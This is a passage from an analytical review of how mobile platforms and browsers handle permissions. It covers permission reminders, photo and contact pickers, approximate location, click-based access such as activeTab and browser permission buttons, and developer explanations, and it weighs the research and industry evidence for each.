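Almuhimedi and colleagues tested reminders on 23 people's own Android phones between May and July 2014. Android still listed permissions at install time, but some versions had a hidden permission manager, AppOps, that let people switch off individual permissions. For the first week, the researchers only recorded what apps did. In the second week, they gave participants access to AppOps and told them about it by email and text message. For the last eight days, they also sent each person one full-screen reminder a day, at a random time between 11 am and 8 pm.

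Each reminder concerned location, contacts, the calendar or call logs. It showed how many apps had accessed the data and how many times in total, and named three of the apps. People could open AppOps, see the number of accesses by each app, or choose to keep sharing the data.

| | Seven days with AppOps only | Eight days with AppOps and reminders |
|---|---|---|
| People who reviewed their permissions | 22 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
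| People who restricted at least one permission | 15 | 16 |
| Permissions restricted, counted separately for each app | 272 | 122 |

People had already made many of the changes they wanted in the second week, which may explain why the reminders seem to have added little in the table. They were also losing interest in AppOps, which 39% of participants opened on the tenth day of the study and only 4% opened four days later. After the reminders began, 21 people opened AppOps in response to one, and 14 of them restricted a permission within ten minutes of opening it. Five people who had restricted nothing in the second week did so in the last phase. The abstract gives the share of participants who restricted further permissions as 58%, which matches neither the 14 (61%) who responded directly nor the 16 (70%) who made any restriction in that phase.

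The study had no control group, so the researchers can't say exactly how many changes people would have made without reminders. Still, the timing makes it very likely that the reminders caused most of the reviews. It is less clear that people benefited from restricting access, although in the last phase only three people restored a permission because an app had stopped working properly.

All eight people the researchers interviewed said that the counts had caught their attention. "It felt like I'm being followed by my own phone," said one man who saw a count of 4,182. He blocked his weather app's access to location and then deleted the app. But the counts came from logs of apps accessing data on the phone, which don't show whether an app sent the data anywhere, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the data had been "shared", as the reminders put it. A high count isn't necessarily a sign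 of abuse either. An app that checks for approaching hail once a minute would pass 5,398 readings in less than four days.

The design also pushed people towards restricting access. The researchers highlighted the button for changing settings and worded the alternative as "Keep sharing my location" to stress what people would lose. This steering may explain some of the effect, so a neutral reminder might be less effective.

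Each reminder about a type of data appeared again four days later, but people opened AppOps after only 11 of the 41 second reminders, compared with 23 of the 41 first ones. Almuhimedi and colleagues suggest that people's preferences don't change in so short a time, but they don't rule out habituation. The second reminders also showed smaller counts, because they covered only the previous four days, while the first ones covered the whole study so far, at least two weeks. People were more likely to open their settings when the counts were high, so the smaller counts could explain part of the drop.

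People sometimes responded to reminders without making a decision about privacy. One woman chose to keep sharing her data because she was at work and had no time to look. Another participant was running when a reminder covered his running app, and he pressed "back" before he had made sense of it. A platform would be wrong to treat such answers as renewed consent.

### The 68% fall in background location data

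Location Sciences, a company that checked location data for advertisers, reported far larger figures. It said background location data fell by 68% and foreground data by 24% after the release of iOS 13. According to MediaPost's *Plummeting Location Data Threatens Key Marketing Functions* (2020), this was based on more than two billion background readings from a UK app publisher between 20 September and 27 October 2019.

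The two billion readings all came from one publisher, whose users may not resemble other iPhone owners. The 68% figure is a fall in the amount of background data, though MediaPost reports it as the share of users who opted out. For example, if ten people out of 100 produce 68% of the background readings and only those ten switch off background access, the data falls by 68% although the other 90 have changed nothing.

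The meaning of the 24% is uncertain too. News reports apply it to foreground data, but iClarified's *iOS 13 Privacy Controls Decreased Background Location Tracking by 68%* (2020) quotes the company's own report as describing "a 24% decrease in GPS data". MarTech's *There's been a nearly 70% decline in always-on location data* also applies it to GPS data. If foreground data did fall by 24%, the reminder is an unlikely cause, because someone who responds to it by choosing the while-in-use option still provides data when the app is open.

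iOS 13 changed several things at once. Besides adding the map, Apple introduced "Allow Once", removed "always" from the first dialog and stopped apps from working out a phone's location from nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices. Anyone who installed an app that autumn saw a different first dialog, whether or not they ever saw a reminder. A comparison with iPhones still running iOS 12 would have helped to rule out other causes, such as a change in the publisher's apps, but it would not have separated the reminder from the other new features.

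Location Sciences also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sold checks on advertisers' suppliers. Soon after the release, in Advertising Week 360's *iOS Changes Spell Concern*, its executive Jason Smith predicted a significant drop in location data and advised advertisers to consider outside checks of this kind.

Other people in the business disagreed about the size of the change. In Digiday's *Apple's new privacy features have further rattled the location-based ad market*, the head of the advertising firm Teemo said that often fewer than half of users agreed to background access, down from almost all three years earlier. The head of another firm, Rippll, had seen no change in the amount of data for sale. Background data from iPhones probably fell, perhaps by a lot, but these figures don't show how much of the fall came from reminders.

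### Objections from developers

Tile sells small tags that people attach to their keys or wallets. Its app needs background access to record where a phone was when it lost contact with a tag. Without that access, the app can record where someone left a wallet only if the app was open at the time.

In January 2020, Tile's chief privacy officer told a congressional subcommittee that Apple's frequent prompts encouraged customers to switch off this access and implied that they shouldn't trust Tile (Daru, *Testimony of Kirsten Daru*, 2020). In its *Response to questions for the record* (2020) that March, Tile complained that the reminder listed the "Change" option first and did not explain what would stop working. Apple would not tell Tile how often the reminders appeared or which customers had changed their settings, so the company could not warn them that their tags no longer worked properly.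 Apple's own Find My app, which also locates lost belongings, did not trigger reminders.

When the reminders began, Tile saw a sharp rise in customers who had granted "always" access and then changed it. This is better evidence about reminders than the advertising figures, because these customers had already granted access and were not responding to the new first dialog. But Tile gave no number for the rise and said it lacked the data to rule out other causes. It also estimated that the number of customers with the right settings fell by "as much as 40%+", but that estimate includes the effects of the other iOS 13 changes.

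Apple replied that it had "not built a business model around knowing a customer's location", according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Report on iOS 13's Frequent Location Tracking Reminders*. After the hearing, Apple also said it was working on a way for developers to offer "Always Allow" during setup, but Tile was still waiting for this at the end of March.

Tile's complaint about missing context is only partly fair, since the reminder included text written by the developer. Its complaint about Find My is stronger. Apple's statement about its business model gives a reason to trust Apple with location data, but it doesn't explain why people need reminders about Tile and not about Apple's competing app, when a person who has forgotten about one may well have forgotten about the other.

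Some users objected as well. The same MacRumors article mentions people who saw reminders every few days even after repeatedly choosing "always allow". Tile quoted a post from Apple's forum describing an elderly father who kept accidentally changing the setting for his home alarm because of the prompts. As with repeated one-time prompts, each reminder gave him another chance to make the mistake.

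### Monthly prompts on the Mac

Apple met stronger resistance when it tested recurring prompts for screen recording in 2024. Test versions of macOS Sequoia made people reauthorise every screen-recording app weekly and after each restart, including ordinary tools for screenshots and for sharing the screen in video calls. One person complained about having to do this for six trusted apps, on Apple's developer forum in *macOS Sequoia adds weekly permission prompt for screenshot and screen recording apps*. That would mean 312 prompts a year, not counting restarts.

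Apple cut the prompts to once a month in response to such feedback, MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024) reported. The person with six apps would see 72 prompts a year. TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly* still called the monthly prompts too frequent, unnecessary and bad for security. These complaints came from people who cared enough to write about the prompts, so they don't show what most Mac users thought or how many revoked access.

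The text made matters worse by describing an app as "requesting to bypass the system private window picker", meaning that the app didn't use Apple's own control for choosing which window to share. One TidBITS reader, who seemed used to understanding such things, didn't understand it.

Apple reportedly wanted the prompts to move developers away from obsolete ways of recording the screen (iDownloadBlog, *macOS Sequoia will annoy you with weekly screen recording permission popups*). If so, Apple was pressuring developers by interrupting users, who could not update the apps themselves. The University of Michigan's *New Alerts in MacOS Sequoia Regarding Screensharing or Finding a Local Device* told staff and students that they could not grant access for longer than a month, and that an app without access could not share their screen. Someone about to present in a video call would therefore almost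 certainly agree, whatever they thought of the app.

### What a useful reminder would contain

A reminder gives people a reason to reconsider only if it contains information they didn't have when they granted access. A map of recorded places or a count of each app's location readings can provide this, but the Mac prompt mainly repeated the original question. A count is easier to judge next to an earlier one, as in "This app read your location 900 times this week, compared with 20 in a normal week."

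People also need an option between keeping the grant as it is and losing the feature. While-in-use access is enough for many apps, but a weather app limited to it couldn't send hail warnings when closed. The app could work with approximate location in the background, but neither of the two choices in the iOS 13 reminder allowed that.

No study has established the best interval. Some of Almuhimedi's participants liked daily reminders and others wanted them weekly. The researchers suggest letting people set the frequency and leaving out apps whose data use the user has already approved. Exempting approved apps would spare Tile's customers repeated questions, but the exemption should end if the app's behaviour changes. For example, the shopping app that goes from one reading a week to one a minute would trigger a new reminder.

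## Can access to selected items replace access to everything?

Access to selected items is usually enough for one-off tasks. Someone who wants to post three photos of a bicycle for sale has no reason to give the marketplace app the rest of their photo library, and someone who wants a weather forecast doesn't need to reveal their street. Platforms limit what apps receive by letting the user pick items in a chooser that the platform runs, or by supplying coarser data, such as an area instead of a point. This doesn't work for some apps, such as a backup app that needs all the photos or a navigation app that needs the exact position.

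### The photo picker and selected-photos access

Android's photo picker is a form of the trusted UI that Felt and colleagues proposed in 2012. It would open, for example, when the bicycle's owner taps "add photos" in the marketplace app.

1. The app asks Android to open the picker. The developer can set a maximum number of items and choose between photos, videos or both.
2. Android shows the owner her library, newest first. The app can't see what is on this screen.
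3. She picks three photos.
4. Android gives the app an address for each of the three, which the app uses to read them.
5. The access ends when the app stops or the phone restarts.

No permission dialog appears, because picking the photos grants access to them. According to Google, a developer can make the access last longer, for instance to finish uploading a large file in the background. Google added this option in a code change by Ezeozue (2022), *Allow apps to take persistable URI grants on picker URIs*, and the extended access survives a restart. The developer, rather than the person who picked the photos, decides whether to extend access.

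Selected-photos access, which arrived with Android 14, suits apps that have their own gallery screen. An ordinary permission dialog lets the user allow access to all photos and videos, select some, or refuse. If she selects three photos, the app gets limited access and can show those three in its gallery. When the app requests access again, Android lets her choose a different set.

Android Developers warns that access to selected photos "expires eventually", but doesn't say when. If a developer hasn't adapted an app to the new option, the grant works like a one-time grant and lapses some time after the user leaves the app. When a phone upgraded to Android 14, apps kept the full access that people had already given them.

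iPhones gained both mechanisms in 2020, with iOS 14. The iPhone's picker needs no permission either, while "Select Photos" in the permission dialog creates a limited library for the app. The user can change the selection in the settings. Apple's 2020 talk on the limited photo library adds two details that are easy to miss. Photos that the app itself saves join the selection automatically, and older apps receive the same "authorized" status as with full access, so they can't tell a limited library from a small one.

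iOS also asks the user whether to keep or change the selection, once each time the app starts afresh and first looks for photos. Developers can switch this prompt off, and Apple recommends doing so once the app has its own button for changing the selection.

### Three photos from a library of 8,000

Suppose the bicycle's owner has 8,000 photos and takes another 200 over the next month. She deletes nothing, changes no settings and keeps using the app.

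| Kind of access | What the app can read now | What it can read next month |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | All 8,000 photos | All 8,200 |
| Selected photos on an iPhone | The 3 she selected | The same 3, and any the app has saved |
| Selected photos on Android | The 3 she selected | At most those 3, and none once the access has expired |
| Android's photo picker | The 3 she picked | None, or those 3 if the developer extended the access |

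The advertisement looks the same in every case. But full access also gives the app 7,997 photos it has no use for, and then 200 more that are added after she answers the dialog. If she photographs her passport three weeks later, the app can read that photo too. None of the options can recover photos the app has already uploaded to its servers.

The picker also withholds the coordinates stored in photos, which matters if the bicycle was photographed outside the owner's house. With selected-photos access, by contrast, an app can request a separate permission to read them. Developers complained about the picker's restriction on the Google Issue Tracker. One argued that it breaks apps for mapping holiday photos or places to pick mushrooms, even when the user is happy to share the location.

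### What an app can infer from ten photos

Full access has become more revealing because AI models can now interpret photos and free text in bulk. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app that shows people what a company could infer about them. They recruited 465 US smartphone owners, who gave the app access to their photos, contacts, calendar and location.

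The app uploaded only ten photos per person, but it chose them itself. It prioritised screenshots, favourites, photos with coordinates, and photos in folders with names such as "private" or "secret". It also sent the person's current location and up to 5,000 contacts and 5,000 calendar entries and reminders. Two openly available models from 2024 then drew conclusions about subjects such as health, money and politics. The system showed each person five conclusions that it had selected as likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate.

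Participants rated 48.8% of these conclusions as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. One came from a screenshot of a cryptocurrency wallet showing its private key, the code that gives access to the money. A calendar entry containing the word "ultrasound" led the model to conclude that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant.

The 48.8% accuracy figure covers only a selection of the models' guesses, and some conclusions were vague enough to fit many people. Radway and colleagues compare their results with an earlier finding that data brokers were right 24.4% of the time about people's age and gender. The two figures cover different kinds of conclusion, so the comparison means little. However, a company with current models and no need to finish within three minutes could probably infer much more than this system did.

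If an app needs only ten photos from a library of 8,000 (0.125%), it matters a great deal who chooses them. The bicycle's owner would pick three pictures of the bicycle, but an app with full access could pick the screenshot of her bank balance. The experiment wasn't designed to test this difference, because the app also accepted partial grants. A photo picker also wouldn't have protected the calendar. The models mentioned photos in only 15.1% of their stated reasons and location in 36.3%.

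After seeing the conclusions, participants were less comfortable sharing all four kinds of data. Comfort fell most for photos and least for contacts, which people had been reluctant to share from the start. About half (52%) said they would handle permissions differently. But the study had no control group, and participants could easily guess that the researchers were interested in privacy concerns. People who say they will be more careful may also soon go back to tapping "Allow".

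### Contacts and files

An address book mostly contains information about other people, who have no say in whether its owner shares it. Before iOS 18, released in 2024, an iPhone user could only share the whole address book with an app or none of it. Granting access also shared any contacts added later, according to BusinessGhana's *iOS 18 cracks down on apps asking for full address book access*.

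The dialog now has two steps. The user first decides whether to share contacts at all, and then whether to share all of them or only selected ones. Sharing only selected contacts limits which ones an app can read, but the app can still change contacts and create new ones.

Apple's *Meet the Contact Access Button* (2024) describes two choosers that people could easily confuse. One gives the app a one-time copy of the chosen contacts. The other adds them to the set of contacts that the app can read from then on. In both, the user taps a friend's name in a list, but only the second lets the app read the friend's new address if the friend later moves.

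Android 17 has a contact picker of the first kind. The developer specifies which details the app needs, such as phone numbers, and the picker has to show the user what those details are. If someone with 400 contacts invites two friends by text message, the app gets two phone numbers instead of 400 full records. The picker restricts access less for group invitations, because a user can select up to 50 contacts at once by default, and developers can raise this to 100, which for some people is most of the address book.

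Android regularly deletes the picker's data once it is more than 24 hours old, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Contact Picker*. But Google tells developers to save the details as soon as they receive them, so in practice the user has given the app a phone number for good. The app doesn't get later changes to the contact, and Android Authority found that a test version of the picker told users so.

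For other files, Android uses scoped storage. Older versions had a storage permission that covered most shared files on the phone. Since Android 10, an app can save its own files without a permission but needs a permission or a system chooser to read files that other apps created.

A file manager can't work with access to only selected files, so Android kept an "All files access" setting that users have to turn on. Google Play's *Preview* of its revised permission rules requires such apps to pass a review, and doesn't allow the setting for apps in which people just select individual files.

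### Approximate location

A photo is either shared or not, but a platform can share an approximate location instead of a precise one. Android Developers' *Request location permissions* puts an approximate location within about three square kilometres and a precise one within about 50 metres or better. On the iPhone, an approximate location is typically a circle with a five-kilometre radius, which covers about 79 square kilometres, or about 26 times the Android area.

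On an iPhone, the location dialog contains a small map with a button labelled "Precise: On". Tapping the button replaces the dot on the map with a large circle, so people can see what the app would receive. Android's dialog lets people choose between "Precise" and "Approximate". On both platforms, people can change this choice later in the settings.

The iPhone's precise-location switch is on by default, so a hurried user gives a weather app their exact location. Developers can prevent this by requesting approximate location by default, which also removes the switch from the dialog. Apple's TV app does this because it uses location only to check whether broadcasting rules allow a match to be shown in the viewer's area.

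Approximate location is enough for a weather app, but turn-by-turn directions don't work with it. An iPhone updates an approximate location only about four times an hour, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 12.5 kilometres between updates. Even with constant updates, the app couldn't tell which of hundreds of streets the driver was on.

When someone who shares only their approximate location asks Apple's Maps for a route, the app requests precise access for that occasion only, so they don't have to change the setting permanently. Apple compares this to "Allow Once", since the precise access lasts until the person stops using the app. The developer has to give a reason, which appears in the dialog.

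A temporary upgrade to precise location doesn't help with features that have to work later. A reminder to buy cat food on leaving the office needs that access whenever the person leaves, so Apple's Reminders app sends people to the settings to grant it permanently.

### How often people choose less, and how apps ask for more

Apple's engineers said in 2020 that "in nearly all cases" people don't want to give other companies' apps their whole photo library. Apple gave no figures then or in its 2024 talk on contacts. When Android 12 introduced its location choice, Android Police (2021) reported that Google had found users will opt to share less. This suggests that some people use such options, but a preference for sharing less doesn't show how often people will make the effort to do so.

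While-in-use access is popular for location, but people may not choose selected photos as often. Choosing "while in use" takes one tap, the same as "all the time", whereas selecting photos takes several more taps than allowing everything, so a person who wants the quickest route has a reason to share the whole library. A picker avoids this problem because the user has to find the photos anyway.

People may also misunderstand how long a selection lasts, just as some of Wijesekera's participants thought an ordinary Android grant covered only one use. Choosing three photos feels like sending them, so people may not realise that an iPhone app can open them again next month.

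Some apps have made sharing contacts a condition of use. Poparazzi and Clubhouse required the full address book, and the photo-sharing app Lapse made new users invite friends before they could join. Limited access doesn't fully prevent this, because an app can check whether its access is limited and refuse to continue until the user shares more. A picker gives the app no lasting permission to check, but a developer can still require a minimum number of items. Radway's study app required at least ten photos and 30 contacts to proceed.

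Developers of social apps have a legitimate complaint, which 9to5Mac reported in *This iOS 18 privacy change could spell doom for new social apps*. Suppose 5% of a woman's 400 contacts already use a new app. With full access, the app can show her all 20. If she shares ten contacts at random, it will find an average of 0.5 matches. She could do better by sharing the friends most likely to have joined, but the feature is meant to tell her who has joined, so she would have to guess.

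### Store rules that require pickers

Developers have little reason to adopt a picker if full access gives them more data. Google Play therefore requires narrower access from apps in its store. Google Play's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives* sets out the rules for photos and contacts, and Android Developers gives the latest dates for contacts and location.

| Data | What the app must normally use | Apps affected | In force from |
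|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos | A system picker | Those built for Android 13 or later | 28 May 2025, after extensions |
| Contacts | The contact picker or a similar tool | Those built for Android 17 or later | 27 January 2027 |
| Precise location for a single action | Android's location button | Those built for Android 17 or later | 27 January 2027 |

*Boosting user privacy and business protection with updated Play policies* (Manuel, 2026) announced the rules for contacts and location in April, when Google planned to enforce them from 28 October 2026. Google has since postponed enforcement by three months, to January 2027. An app built for Android 16 can keep requesting the whole address book after that, at least until Google Play requires it to support a newer version.

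Apps can keep broad access if their main functions need it, but the developer has to submit a form explaining why the picker isn't enough. Having built their own picker doesn't count as a reason. For contacts, the form lists backup, keyboards that complete names, AI assistants and friend matching among the possible uses. Friend matching is a large exception, since it covers the kind of app with the most to gain from a full address book. How much this exception matters will depend on how strictly Google reviews the forms.

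Google also appears to prefer pickers to selected-photos access. An app qualifies for one of its developer programmes only if people choose photos through the picker or an equivalent tool. Under Android Developers' *AEP guideline*, requesting the photo permission and handling a limited selection well is not enough.

Store rules can also change defaults for people who never read permission dialogs closely. After Google's April announcement, Adalo, a tool for building apps without code, made approximate location the default for the Android apps its customers publish. Customers who need precise location now have to switch it on, according to Adalo's *New Location Permission Options When Publishing Android Apps*. Existing apps get the change only when their developers republish them.

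## Can a user's own click serve as the permission?

A click can replace a permission dialog when the user clicks to do a task and the platform can determine exactly which access the task needs. Photo and contact pickers already work this way. Buttons can likewise grant access to a camera, a location or a web page, but not access that is needed before the user clicks anything.

### Access control gadgets

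*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) describes how an operating system could provide such buttons, which it calls access control gadgets. They are a form of trusted UI, like the embedded buttons that Felt and colleagues proposed. When the user presses a camera button, for example, a separate system program takes one picture and passes it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it can't delay the picture until the camera is pointing at something else.

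To stop a malicious app from tricking the user into pressing the button, the system keeps the button opaque and disables it if anything covers part of it. The button also has to stay in one place for 200 milliseconds before it works, so an app can't slip it under a finger that is about to press something else. Apps can't generate presses, and pressing a fake copy of the button doesn't grant permission.

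A button press can also start a longer grant. A navigation app could have a button that starts and stops location access, and a backup app could have one that schedules access every 12 hours. Permanent access would require an extra confirmation.

To see how many apps could work like this, the researchers examined 100 popular Android apps and found 143 uses of resources such as the camera, contacts and location. Of these, 89 (62%) directly followed something the user did. Another 11 could run on a schedule, 12 needed permanent access, and 11 served purposes such as advertising. The researchers could not classify the other 20. They concluded that only five of the 100 apps needed permanent access, but that count excludes advertising, so more than five developers would probably have objected.

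The researchers judged that their design would also have prevented 61 of 70 known flaws in Chrome and Firefox that exposed such resources. In a survey of 186 people, most of them men, the majority thought an app should not use the camera, send a text or read their location until they pressed the relevant button. Most believed that apps already had to wait before using the camera or sending a text, but not before reading their location.

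A genuine press can still be misleading about what the user wants. Roesner and colleagues give the example of a noughts-and-crosses game that uses location buttons as its circles, so a player who is only trying to win presses a button that shares their location.

Wijesekera and colleagues object that apps use sensitive resources too often for every access to have its own click, and that many legitimate accesses happen without the user starting them. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because one click can cover a whole session and because the two groups counted different things. An app that reads the location every minute adds one use to Roesner's count but 1,440 requests a day to Wijesekera's. The second objection is stronger. An app that warns of hailstorms, for example, may need the user's location when the user hasn't clicked anything. The user could schedule that access in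 advance, but this would be a standing grant with narrower conditions.

### What host permissions allow

Browser extensions already widely use clicks as permissions. An extension is a small program that adds a function to the browser, such as translating pages or blocking ads. To work with a website, it usually needs a host permission, which specifies the sites it can access, from a single site to every site (with the pattern "&lt;all_urls&gt;").

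According to MDN's developer reference page *host_permissions*, host permissions let an extension run its own code inside pages, read the address and title of each tab, and observe network requests. With a further permission, the extension can also read cookies, including those that keep people logged in.

Chrome accurately describes all-sites access as "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit". In *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions*, Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes (2024) built an extension that managed cookies but also sent them to another server. They used the stolen cookies to get into their own test accounts at Google, Amazon and Facebook without the passwords. A harmless extension can also become dangerous, because extensions update automatically and keep their permissions.

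Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes also collected 156,783 extensions from the Chrome and Firefox stores. The all-sites pattern appeared in 34% of the Chrome extensions (40,363 of 119,152) and 35% of the Firefox ones (13,180 of 37,631). These figures understate how many people are affected, because popular extensions request all-sites access more often. *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues, 2021) found that 47 of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions requested it.

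Kariryaa and colleagues also asked 353 people about ten things an extension might do, such as copying usernames and passwords to an outside server. People mostly knew about the useful features of their extensions but knew little about what else the permissions allowed. Some of the ten scenarios were possible only if the user took extra steps, such as installing a companion program, so the questions were an imperfect test of the warnings. Participants preferred wording that made clear what an extension could access. Safari's warning at the time mentioned passwords, phone numbers and credit cards, while Firefox's said only "Access your data for all web sites".

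### A translator that waits for a click

Many extensions could use a permission called activeTab instead. It gives an extension temporary access to the tab in front of the user when she clicks the extension's toolbar button, picks its entry in the right-click menu, uses its keyboard shortcut or accepts its suggestion in the address bar. According to Google, the extension can then read the page's address and title and observe the page's requests to its own site. It can also run code in the page if the developer has declared a separate scripting permission. The access ends when the user goes to another site or closes the tab.

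Suppose a woman installs an extension that translates pages. The table compares what the extension can read with access to all sites and with only activeTab.

| What she does | All-sites access | activeTab |
|---|---|---|
| Opens her email | Can read it | No access |
| Opens a French newspaper in a second tab | Can read the article | No access |
| Clicks the translate button | Translates the article | Gains access and translates the article |
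| Follows a link to another article on the same site | Can read it | Can read it without another click |
| Opens her bank's website in a third tab | Can read her balance | No access to the bank's page |
| Returns to the second tab and goes to a shopping site | Can read it | Loses access |
| Goes back to the newspaper | Can read it | No access until she clicks again |

She gets the same translation either way, but activeTab keeps her email and bank balance out of the extension's reach. If criminals took over the extension, they would have to wait for her to click it before they could read a page. This is less convenient, because the extension couldn't detect a French page and offer to translate it before she clicked.

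Chrome shows no installation warning for activeTab, so the user may not realise that her click grants access. She might click the toolbar button to change the extension's settings while her bank's page is open. Her click is then poor evidence that she wants the extension to read the page, although the access is much narrower than a standing grant for every site.

### Who decides where an extension runs?

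An extension's developer decides whether to use activeTab, but Chrome users can impose a similar restriction. Since Chrome 70, they have been able to let an extension run only when clicked, automatically on specific sites, or automatically on all the sites it requested. Google's *User controls for host permissions* explains that the "on click" setting makes the extension behave much as if it used activeTab. With "specific sites", the extension runs automatically on the chosen sites and waits for a click on the others.

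A developer can also make host permissions optional and request them while the extension is running. Our translator could start with activeTab and request standing access to the newspaper when the user ticks "always translate this site". Chrome allows such a request only after a user action. But an extension that gives up the permission can regain it without another prompt, according to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*. An extension giving up access is therefore not the same as the user revoking it.

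Browsers differ in what they grant at installation:

| Browser | At installation | The user's other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Warns the user and grants all requested sites | On click, specific sites or all sites |
| Firefox, since version 127 | Includes the requested sites in the installation prompt | Revoke access at any time |
| Safari | Does not list the requested sites | One site, one day, or all sites permanently |

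SecureMac's *Browser extensions and your privacy* describes the options in Safari 14. The one-day option suits someone who needs a translator for a day's research.

In *MV3 broad host permissions question*, Carothers (2021) asked how to request access to sites only when needed. Simeon Vincent of the Chrome team replied that "on click" was meant to become the default. He said this was one of the main reasons for Manifest V3, the current extension format, but that work on the user interface had taken longer than expected. By November 2024, Google was assuring developers in *Prepare your extension as we begin testing a new extensions menu* (2024) that extensions would still get access to every requested site at installation.

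Google instead began testing a menu that makes the existing controls easier to find. An extension without access to a page can show an "Allow" button there. Clicking it gives the extension lasting access to the site, whereas clicking the extension's own button may give access only until the user leaves. Google's list of extension changes, which runs to Chrome 153, includes no general release of the menu.

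Some developers dislike the new extensions menu. In *The new extensions menu is unwieldy due to overabundance of extraneous info*, woxxom (2025) argued that people almost never need to adjust site access. Oliver Dunk of Google replied that many users give extensions broad access without fully understanding what it means. Another developer, Alexei Miagkov, said that Google should make its extension store safe instead of expecting users to protect themselves. He is right that site controls are no substitute for removing malicious extensions, but they can limit the damage when the store's review misses one.

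Firefox's experience suggests why Google might hesitate to change the default. Before version 127, Firefox did not include the host permissions of Manifest V3 extensions in its installation prompt, so users could install an extension without granting the access it needed to work. Mozilla's *Manifest V3 Updates* (2024) called this "a major hurdle" and cited feedback from users and developers. Firefox then moved the request back to installation but let users revoke the access later.

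### When a click comes too late

An ad blocker has to stop requests before the browser sends them. If it waited for a click, the page would already have loaded the ads and contacted the trackers. If a user sets a blocker to "on click" in Chrome and then grants it access to a page, Chrome prompts the user to reload the page so that the blocker can intercept the requests. Waiting for a click also fails when an extension needs cookies from a site that isn't open in any tab, because there is no page to click on.

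Not every request for access to all sites is excessive. Three of the five popular extensions that Kariryaa and colleagues studied were ad blockers. Another was Honey, which finds discount codes. Honey could wait for a click at the checkout, though some shoppers would forget to press the button.

A blocker can also be limited in what it does on each site. It can give the browser a list of rules for blocking or changing requests, so that it doesn't inspect them itself. Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes found that a test extension using such rules could alter cookies but not steal them. The extension could act on every site without a click, but the rules alone didn't let it read what people did there.

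### Buttons in web pages

Websites usually request the camera or location through a script, which can open the browser's prompt when the user doesn't expect it. Requiring a click somewhere on the page first "isn't much of a filter", according to the notes of a W3C standards meeting, *Page Embedded Permission Control* (2024). A click on "next article", for example, would show that a person is present but not that she wants to share her location.

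Chrome now offers buttons that a site places in its page but the browser controls. Like access control gadgets, they must be opaque and easy to read, and sites can't distort them freely. But according to Chromium's *Technical README*, the click only opens a confirmation prompt. People at the W3C meeting thought browsers could probably skip the prompt for low-risk permissions or when the user had already granted access. Chrome for Developers explains that the location button skips it when the user has already granted access, so a second click can simply update the position.

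Google tested a single type of button for several permissions in Chrome 126 to 143, then switched to separate buttons after feedback from Apple and Mozilla. The location button came first, in Chrome 144. A combined camera and microphone button followed in Chrome 151, which began rolling out on 28 July (Google, 2026), and Google's notes for Chrome 153 describe separate buttons for the two. When Chromium's developers sought approval to release the location button (*Intent to Ship*, 2025), Mozilla supported the idea and the developers of WebKit, Safari's engine, had not taken a position. Chromium's developers expected the button to work only in browsers based on Chromium.

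The button most clearly helps people who refused access earlier and have changed their minds. Viana and Le (2026), in *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element*, report that about 10% of such users at Cisco managed to grant access through the old prompts, compared with more than 65% through the button. Someone who blocked her microphone by mistake can now unblock it as she joins a call, without searching the browser's settings.

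Other results are harder to interpret. Google's *Rethink web permissions* (2025) reports that failures to start a camera or microphone fell by 46.9% at Zoom, but this figure compares results before and after the change. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, saw 20% more successful location requests, but it had added an explanation along with the button. In a controlled test at ZapImóveis, a Brazilian property site, 54.4% of people who had previously refused access granted it through the button. Google gives no matching figure for the group without the button. First-time decisions took slightly longer at ZapImóveis, whereas the W3C notes report that decisions in the wider trial were 25% to 30% faster.

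In nearly all of these results, a grant counts as a success. Clicking "use microphone" is good evidence that someone wants to use the microphone now, but not that the site should still have access next week. The W3C notes report that more people chose a one-time grant when they used the button, and that the overall grant rate did not fall, but give no figures for either.

Sites can still open the old prompt from a script. Google Play can require Android developers to use a location button, but the web has no central store that could do the same. Websites will therefore adopt permission buttons mainly if the buttons get them more grants. Yoav Weiss, a reviewer of the Chromium proposal, had heard concerns that the strict design rules might discourage developers.

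## How do developers' explanations affect what people grant?

People grant more requests when the developer gives a reason, but there is much less evidence that they understand those requests better. Some requests do need explaining, because few people would guess the reason from a dialog that names only the app and the data. In *iOS permission dialogs* (2012), the developer of the reading app Instapaper wrote that the app requested access to location to switch to dark mode at sunset, and to contacts for optional features such as finding friends.

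### Where the explanation appears

On an iPhone, developers can add a short explanation of a request's purpose to Apple's permission dialog. According to 9to5Mac, iOS 6 let developers do this for requests to access contacts, calendars, reminders and photos. Apple's *Write clear purpose strings*, a talk for developers, recommends keeping these explanations clear and concise.

On Android, developers put the explanation, or rationale, on their own screen, which can appear before the system's dialog or after a refusal. Websites can explain a request anywhere on the page and at any time.

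A pre-prompt is a screen that a developer shows before the platform's permission dialog. It can just explain the request, or it can also offer a choice, with buttons such as "Continue" and "Not now". "Continue" opens the platform's dialog, and "Not now" closes the pre-prompt without opening the dialog.

| Explanation | Who draws the screen | When it appears | What happens if the user says no there |
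|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose text on an iPhone | Apple | In the permission dialog | iOS does not show that dialog again |
| Android rationale after a refusal | The developer | After the user refuses in the system's dialog | The earlier refusal stands |
| Pre-prompt | The developer | Before the platform's dialog | The platform records no refusal |
| Explanation on a web page | The website | Before, beside or after the browser's prompt | If the prompt has not opened yet, the browser records no refusal |

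### Why developers ask before the platform does

iOS and Android limit how often an app can show the permission dialog, so a refusal is hard to reverse. The developer has to persuade the user to find the right switch in the settings. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) examined 720 sentences from the rationales of popular Android apps and found that 24% directed people to the settings.

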